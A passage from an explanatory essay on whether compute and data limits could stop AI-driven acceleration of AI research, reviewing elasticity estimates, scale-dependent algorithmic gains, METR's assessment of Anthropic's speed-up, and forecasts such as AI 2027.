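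The frontier-experiments version has worse data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, the ratio that The Information reported for OpenAI in 2024. Their assumption keeps the number of frontier experiments constant. A different but steady ratio would not affect the estimate of σ, but Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over the decade. The estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments also suggests a very different ratio, although the two sources may define research differently. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, treat the result as inconclusive.

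If labour and compute are complements, a software explosion in Whitfill and Wu's model requires ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve. If ideas did get easier to find, a fixed team of people would already be making accelerating progress without help from AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

### Getting more from each experiment

Davidson doubts that estimates from factories apply to AI research. They usually come from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while an explosion would multiply research labour by thousands or millions. The estimates also measure the effect of more workers but not of better ones. In a survey that Forethought cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best instead of its median.

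He also points out that estimates of ρ over longer periods are closer to 0, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise their work around whichever input is plentiful. A factory may take decades to do this, but he thinks fast-thinking AI researchers might do it in days or weeks. They could do so in three main ways.

If researchers can test an idea at a thousandth of full size and extrapolate, the compute for one full-size run is enough for 1,000 tests. Davidson argues that researchers must already be doing something like this. Over the past decade, the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can now perform fewer full-size runs. If progress depended on such runs, he argues, it should have slowed.

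Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, replies that "small" experiments have grown too. A leading company's small test may use dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, which would have been a huge experiment a few years ago. Over the past decade, researchers have managed with tests that were small relative to the largest models, but those tests kept growing. Their progress therefore doesn't show that they could manage with a fixed stock of chips, which would stop that growth.

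**Better choice of experiments.** Researchers with plenty of time to think can discard weak ideas before testing them, design experiments that answer several questions, and stop a run as soon as it is clearly failing. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, gives some early evidence. It required Anthropic's Opus 5.0 to keep thinking between experiments until it had produced at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. The model then used compute 1.38 times as efficiently as at its ordinary maximum effort, but the total cost was 53 per cent higher.

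The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped. Even if the central estimate is right, the gain is equivalent to only 1.4 months of progress on the study's trend. The result also comes from one model thinking for longer, and a much better researcher might gain more from the same amount of thought.

When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many test models of a given ability. Davidson thinks this undermines the argument for a cap, because the supply of experiments (K in the equation) grows along with the supply of researchers (L). The pace of progress can therefore keep rising even if the two are complements.

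This reply fails if researchers need test models nearly as large as the largest models. Better algorithms make test runs and the largest runs more effective in the same proportion, so the company can still perform only as many full-size runs as before. The reply works only if researchers can still learn from a test model of fixed ability as the best models move further ahead of it.

Davidson adds that progress needs only one route that avoids the bottleneck. For example, AI researchers might improve the software around a model, which takes few large experiments. This is a fair objection to treating all research as a single process, but much then depends on the total gain from such routes.

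### Methods that pay off only at large scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested how much past improvements depended on the size of the training run. They trained small language models with and without particular changes and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same accuracy. They also compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an earlier leading design for language models, at a range of sizes.

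Most changes had a small effect that stayed about the same at every size. Together they saved less than a factor of ten. The Transformer was different. It was about eight times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of accuracy and 29 times at a higher one, and the difference kept growing with the amount of compute. Extrapolating to the large training runs of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed a total gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012, made up of three factors:

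| Source | Gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| Replacing the LSTM with the Transformer | 352 times |
| Using Chinchilla's balance of data and parameters | 3.7 times |
| All the other changes they included | 2.6 times |

On a logarithmic scale, the first two account for 88 per cent of the total. (Tadepalli's figure of 6,930 came from an earlier version of the study.)

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), by Josephson's team, found a similar pattern. On a model with 165 million parameters, three changes that work at any size together reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. For changes that need a lot of compute, the paper cites gains of 10 to 50 times or more at large scale. One of these is multi-query attention, which saves memory. Its value wasn't obvious when researchers introduced it in 2019, because they tested it mainly on small models that had memory to spare. It later became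 important in much larger models.

These results weaken the plan to use smaller experiments but don't rule it out. The Transformer's advantage was smaller at small scale, but it was still a factor of eight, which is easy to detect. Gundlach and colleagues also discovered that the advantage grows with scale, and they did so by training models with fewer than 30 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards. So researchers can sometimes identify a method that will be useful at larger scale by testing it at several small sizes and extrapolating.

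But extrapolating from small experiments can mislead. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues ran experiments to find how to divide compute between a bigger model and more data. They recommended too little data, partly because they had relied on small models. At the sizes they tested, their recommendation worked about as well as the later Chinchilla rule, whose advantage appeared only in bigger runs. Conversely, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

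Researchers also have to test changes together. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate gains from the changes they tested, which predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but making all the changes at once gave a 7.9-fold improvement. With 20 promising changes there are 190 possible pairs and more than a million combinations, so a company can't replace every combined test with a separate small one.

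Better judgement about what to test could narrow down the combinations, but an AI would need more of it if its experiments were small. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that more compute makes the best methods easier to recognise. In a large enough training run, even a badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM, so a researcher with poor judgement would still notice that the Transformer was better.

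The Chinese company DeepSeek is probably the best evidence that a shortage of chips needn't stop progress. The final training run of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. But Josephson notes that the most valuable methods DeepSeek used work best at scale. DeepSeek also had many chips, though fewer than the richest companies.

In the LessWrong discussion of Josephson's essay, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a commenter guessed that if a company lost four-fifths of its compute, its algorithmic progress might slow by a factor of about 2 with human researchers and 3.5 with fully automated research. The automated slowdown would be larger because the company would lose chips for running its AI researchers as well as chips for experiments.

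### Why fixed chips could halve r

Limited computing power creates a second bottleneck for methods that work best at large scale. Even if an AI can find these methods without running experiments, their value stops growing on a fixed stock of chips because training runs can't keep getting bigger.

Forethought estimates the size of this effect from the earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' study. From 2017 to 2025, algorithmic efficiency doubled about every seven months at the growing size of actual training runs, but only about every 13 months for runs fixed at 10¹⁸ operations. Almost all of the gain at that fixed size came from a single invention, the Transformer.

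In his September 2026 Forethought essay on data bottlenecks, Davidson conceded that algorithmic progress might be half as fast with constant training compute, which would halve r and "very plausibly block" a software intelligence explosion. Halving Ho and Whitfill's central estimate of r for language models lowers it from 1.89 to about 0.95, just below the value needed for acceleration. Their range becomes roughly 0.5 to 1.6.

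That does not yet account for scarce experiments. If both problems apply in full, r falls to about a sixth of its original value, and acceleration is very unlikely. But the two reductions may overlap, since experiments partly serve to find the methods that work at large scale.

Other corrections would raise r. Epoch AI notes that several estimates of r assume that efficiency improves threefold a year, but the essay's best guess is now about tenfold, once the later stages of training are included. Tenfold growth is about twice as many doublings a year as threefold growth, so if research effort grew at the same rate as before, this correction would roughly double r and cancel the halving. The correction is very uncertain, because the essay's 80 per cent interval for the rate of improvement runs from twofold to 50-fold a year.

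Forethought adds that larger training runs may make use of many methods that don't help in smaller ones. If an intelligence explosion began at a company with far more compute than anyone has today, its AI researchers might find many improvements that past researchers had no reason to look for. Gains measured at one fixed, small scale would then be a poor guide to what these AI researchers could achieve. This is possible, but we can't tell how many such methods remain undiscovered.

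The evidence that most progress depends on scale is also weaker than it looks from the numbers. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated across several orders of magnitude, and a 25 per cent change in the gap between the two designs' scaling exponents would alter the totals. They did not test better training data or the later stages of training. Epoch AI agrees with Davidson that better data may explain much of the measured progress, since models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. If AI can keep improving its own training data with a fixed supply of chips, this bottleneck would be less severe.

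Epoch AI's essay leans towards the view that compute is a strong bottleneck, but still gives about a 15 per cent chance that software could improve by five orders of magnitude in a year. Davidson's estimate for almost the same event, without any new hardware, was 10 to 40 per cent. Their forecasts therefore differ less than their disagreement about the bottleneck would suggest.

### Experiments that could settle the question

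Ho and Whitfill propose three kinds of experiment. One would give groups of researchers randomly chosen amounts of compute and measure how much each group improves an algorithm. Another would test whether methods from small training runs also work in large ones. A third would change the training data and the algorithm separately to measure how much each contributed to progress.

Random assignment would avoid the main weakness of Whitfill and Wu's data. AI companies chose how many people to hire and how many chips to buy, and they increased both as their models grew, so it is hard to tell which caused the progress. In a trial, the organisers would set each group's labour and compute. If ten times the compute greatly improved a group's results and ten times the labour barely did, compute would be the bottleneck.

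But a trial of ordinary size couldn't measure the cap. With equal weights, ten times the labour makes progress 2.8 times as fast if ρ is −0.2 and 3.2 times as fast if ρ is 0. Few trials would be precise enough to distinguish these results, even though progress is capped at 32 times as fast in the first case and has no cap in the second. With a thousand times the labour, progress would be 10 times as fast in the first case and 32 times as fast in the second, a difference that is much easier to detect. A company could run a trial that large with AI agents, though not by hiring people.

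Nobody appears to have published such a trial. Whitfill and Wu said in August 2025 that they planned to run randomised trials, but in September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues still listed one among the evidence they wanted. They also suggested cheaper versions that would use AI labour or survey managers. *TasteVal* ran a related test, varying how much one AI system thought between experiments, but it doesn't show what happens when thousands of agents share a fixed number of chips.

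Gundlach and colleagues came closest to running the proposed test of scale, but they used only small models. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that checking whether a method works at the largest scale takes enough compute to train a leading model, which very few organisations have. Those organisations probably already have much of the relevant data, because each time they scale up a method they learn whether the results of the small experiments were right. In a November 2026 podcast from Forethought, Tillman and Davidson discussed the case for making such data public.

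## What has been measured and how forecasts include the limits

Without randomised trials, outsiders have had to estimate how strong the self-improvement loop is from test scores, staff surveys and figures that AI companies choose to release. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues made the most explicit attempt and concluded that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself. Two months later, an outside team reported that progress at one company had roughly doubled in speed, which is compatible with that conclusion.

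### The 15 per cent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, on one scale. Each AI model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness a. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

so a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. Epoch AI chooses the values that best fit all the scores it has, which lets it compare models that took different tests. A point on the index is a small step. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7.

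Ten times the training compute has added about 15 points, so one point takes roughly 15 per cent more effective compute. If researchers gain that 15 per cent from better algorithms, the next 15 per cent will be harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues assume that it takes 15 per cent more research effort, which corresponds to a returns parameter r of 1. They base this on algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both having grown about threefold a year. If the extra point also makes research 15 per cent more productive, the two effects cancel, and progress keeps its pace without any more people or chips. If it raises research productivity by more than 15 per cent, progress accelerates.

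The estimate of the actual return starts in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with Claude Code, its tool for delegating programming to AI. At that time there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. A trial of early-2025 tools by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that software developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, although they thought it had made them faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a compound return of about 9 per cent per point.

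Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the figure would mean that Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its AI or to lose it and have technical employees who did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Redwood Research considered that very unlikely. The survey was also about Claude Mythos Preview, which is not the model used to count the 16 points.

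Surveys of this kind are generally weak evidence. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers, asking separately how much faster AI made people and how much more value they produced. The answers put the gain at 1.4 to 2 times, but METR warned that respondents struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, it concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the small sample and the framing of the questions.

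The 9 per cent figure could also be too low for the latest models, because it is an average over the whole period and Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising. If the return rose steadily from zero, it would have reached about 17 per cent by the last of the 16 points, which is above the threshold. So even if the fourfold figure were right, the average could not show whether the latest models had passed the threshold.

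### Why Naam finds a larger gap

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, compared with only 1.8 times on Cunningham and colleagues' figures. Naam credits their model in his chart of the loop, so the difference presumably comes from the inputs.

In that model, if the gap is 5 to 10 times, each point adds only 1.5 to 3 per cent to research productivity. Together, 16 points multiply productivity by 1.3 to 1.6 instead of by four. The table shows how the gap changes when one input changes and the others keep the values Cunningham and colleagues set.

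| Change | Threshold per point | Return per point | Strengthening needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% | 1.8 times |
| AI makes staff twice as productive | 15% | 4% | 3.6 times |
| AI makes staff 1.4 times as productive | 15% | 2% | 7.3 times |
| Staff gain fourfold, but labour is a third of research inputs | 15% | 3% | 5.3 times |
| Research inputs grow tenfold a year | 32% | 9% | 3.7 times |
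| Algorithms improve tenfold a year | 7% | 9% | None |

The gap depends most on the productivity figure. Just replacing Anthropic's survey with the range from METR's survey gives a gap between 3.6 and 7.3. Counting engineers as only one input to research has the same effect, because chips for experiments don't become four times as productive when engineers do. If engineers become twice as productive and labour is a third of research inputs, the gap is nearly 11.

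The last two rows depend on figures that only AI companies have. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that AI has become much more valuable in research. The increase also suggests that research inputs have been growing faster than threefold a year, in which case each unit of input achieves less than they assumed. But if algorithms have been improving tenfold a year, as Epoch AI now guesses, the loop is already strong enough. The calibration therefore can't settle whether the loop is strong enough, and Naam asks for better data, as do Cunningham and colleagues.

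### Faster coding and faster research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did before 2025. Anthropic adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

METR researcher Kwa (2026) tried to work out what an eightfold increase in code implies for research. If each line is as good and as concise as before, standard economic models all imply that coding agents have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR disagree with the modelling. The premise is also doubtful, because AI-written code tends to be longer, and people write programs they would once have done without when code takes less effort to write. If each research result now comes with four times as much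 code, eight times the code means only twice the results.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) uses a broader measure and estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the AI's part in it on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. "Leading" means that the AI does most of a task from high-level instructions while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work but did none of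 it fully autonomously.

Claude is therefore rating its own work, and a person might have rated some of the tasks differently. The share also doesn't translate directly into speed. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and had no effect on the rest, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Its help with most of the other tasks would increase that figure, but the rating doesn't measure by how much.

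The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that delegating tasks, automating them, automating a whole process, making faster progress and setting off an intelligence explosion are all different things. He expects people to keep the work between the tasks, which is hard to specify but essential. He cites software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers, and he says the benefits to the people who use the software remain unclear. This is good evidence about ordinary software companies. An AI company differs in one respect, because it uses its own product to do its work, so a better model speeds up the next project.

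Tests of research skill give mixed results. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Mythos Preview chose better next steps in AI research than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025. Recent models also beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but they often fail at complex debugging. Salvaggio attributes the pattern to training that rewards answers a computer can check. Computers can't check the choice of what to investigate as easily as they can check code.

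### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best measurement of actual progress comes from METR, whose staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

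METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate relies partly on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models are less tuned to the tests than its competitors'.

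METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the speed-up, and thought that other factors had probably contributed to its start in late 2025. More compute is an obvious candidate. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay about Mythos Preview's jump in scores, suggests that the model may simply have been unusually large, in which case progress would fall back once compute returned to trend. It also raises the possibility that Anthropic tunes its models to its internal tests. METR's figure includes later models that Anthropic had not released, which is evidence against a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that anyone who looked only at public models could still have taken Mythos for a one-off.

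Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. By Mowshowitz's account, METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing return that would stop progress from speeding up further. This finding bears most directly on the limits, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

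Anthropic's public account was more cautious than its private one. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private account gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, although Anthropic thought the estimate more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private account. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

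### What a doubling implies about the loop

Anthropic was adding staff and chips throughout, so a doubled pace doesn't show that progress has become self-sustaining. A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still increase the progress that people and chips produce.

On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, the loop has 56 per cent of the strength it needs to sustain itself. Every 1 per cent of progress from other sources therefore brings another 0.56 per cent through better AI, which brings another 0.31 per cent, and so on. The total is 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3 per cent, so progress would eventually be about 2.3 times as fast as without the loop. Naam estimates that the loop has a tenth to a fifth of the necessary strength, which would speed progress up by only 11 to 25 per cent.

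METR's estimate falls between the two. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone makes it 1.72 times as fast. A loop with 42 per cent of the necessary strength would do that. METR's lowest plausible figure, 1.3, corresponds to 19 per cent, close to the top of Naam's range. Its highest, 3, corresponds to 62 per cent. This rough calculation treats the strength as constant. Progress also takes time to respond to a stronger loop, so the true strength in October 2026 may have been higher than these figures.

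Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, drew a more dramatic conclusion. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the pace of capability growth, it must have sped up researchers far more:

1. Capability depends on both compute and algorithms. If compute grows as before, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra allows for uncertainty by using 2 to 3.
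2. Algorithms depend on both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of experiments is unchanged, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the labour gain has to be larger still, perhaps tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about twelvefold from the latest internal models, which fits. But these are again self-reports, and the second step assumes that extra labour can always make up for scarce experiments. Under the equation behind the cap on research speed, with equal weights, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress takes 9 times the labour if ρ is 0, 12 times if it is −0.2 and 22 times if it is −0.4. If ρ is −1, no amount of labour is enough, because the cap is 2. METR's result is therefore some evidence against the lowest caps, but it is compatible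 with a cap of 32.

The twelvefold figure alone would also not be enough to put the loop above the 15 per cent threshold. A rise from a fourfold to a twelvefold gain would meet that threshold only if the models improved by no more than about seven index points in between.

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported in October 2026 that Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. In late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International. These statements can both be true, because when ideas are getting harder to find, a company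 may need more and more help from AI just to keep up its old pace.

### How forecasts treat the limits

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, includes a severe bottleneck, although it is often taken as a forecast without any. In March 2027, its fictional company runs 200,000 copies of an AI programmer, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working 30 times as fast. Algorithmic progress becomes only four times as fast, because coding is just one part of research. It becomes about 50 times as fast later that year, once AI is also better than people at deciding what to try. Compute keeps growing throughout. Capping the pace of research at 32 times would rule out the 50-fold pace unless the company acquired more chips for experiments, and a cap of 5.7 times would hold progress to little more than the March pace.

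In December 2025, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, replaced the methods behind the scenario with a model that combines coding labour, computing power for experiments and skill at choosing which experiments to run. The new model put the full automation of coding about three years later than the earlier model did, mainly because it predicted a smaller speedup of research from AI before that point. METR's finding is evidence against that revision, since AI has roughly doubled Anthropic's pace while people still take part in all of its research.

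Forethought's estimates cover only how far software could improve on a fixed stock of chips. A fall in r, the returns to software research, could stop the acceleration, but a steady shortage of data would only slow it.

Chan and colleagues also start from full automation and discuss diminishing returns, compute, data, tasks that resist automation and slow processes such as training runs. They calculate that the pace could rise tenfold in about a year and a half, but this calculation includes only diminishing returns. They don't quantify the other limits, mostly because nobody has the numbers. On data, they note that the supply of internet text is on course to be too small to support even the current rate of progress after 2028, but that AI research can use its own test results instead. They judge that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion but are probably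 approaching it.

Cunningham and colleagues add a limit that most forecasts leave out, which is that AI may improve some parts of the training process much more than others. Suppose two processes each account for half of training costs, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI reduces the cost of that process to zero, the total falls by only half, and the acceleration ends as a "growth spurt". They think that acceleration in the near future is more likely to be confined to tasks a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, than to be general.

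In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the main limit on the pace of AI's effects will be people and organisations. On this view, neither a shortage of chips nor a faster research loop makes much difference to the wider world in the short run. Because the claim is about AI's effects, evidence that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast doesn't contradict it.

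| Forecast | What grows | What stays fixed | If a limit tightens |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Compute, AI labour and research judgement | Roughly the number of human researchers | A low cap on research speed removes the last and fastest stage |
| Forethought's software estimates | Algorithmic efficiency and AI labour | Chips | Halving r may stop acceleration |
| Chan and colleagues | AI labour after full automation | Chips and the value of r | Harder-to-find ideas delay or prevent the tenfold pace; other limits have no number |
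| Cunningham and colleagues' calibration | AI capability and algorithmic efficiency | Human labour and chips | Halving the return to research doubles the 15% threshold |
| Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan | AI capability | No fixed input; institutions change slowly | Slower adoption delays the effects, whatever happens to capability |

### Dated predictions so far

*AI 2027* overestimated early progress on SWE-bench, a programming test. It predicted that AI would solve 85 per cent of the problems by the middle of 2025, but the LessWrong commenter tdko pointed out near the deadline that the best score was 75 per cent. Its forecasts of research speed have been more accurate. The scenario predicted that algorithmic progress would be 1.5 times as fast in early 2026 and three times as fast in January 2027. Cotra estimates 2 to 3 times for October 2026, which is why Mowshowitz describes events as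 several months ahead of the scenario.

Several forecasters expected a smaller speed-up than METR found. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. Naam wrote in a heading of his September essay that there were no signs of acceleration, and less than six weeks later METR reported a sign of acceleration. In the same essay, Naam had warned that forecasters keep underestimating AI progress and that he might be the next to do so. His main claim, that the loop is well short of sustaining itself, still holds, although METR's central estimate implies a smaller gap than his does.

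Some predictions that a limit would soon slow progress have yet to come true. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, reported that the length of task AI models can complete, measured in human working time, was growing tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, took up a sizeable share of compute spending. At Anthropic, progress sped up through October 2026, but this was measured on a different index, and the forecast also covers 2027.

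Other forecasts have yet to be tested. In a 2025 METR study cited by Cunningham and colleagues, experts gave a 20 per cent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8 per cent. One company may already have reached twice the old rate. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolated Anthropic's automation figures to nearly full automation of its research by the end of 2027. Narayanan predicts no sudden change even if the share of tasks led by AI approaches 100 per cent. If Todd's trend holds, that prediction can be tested within about a year.
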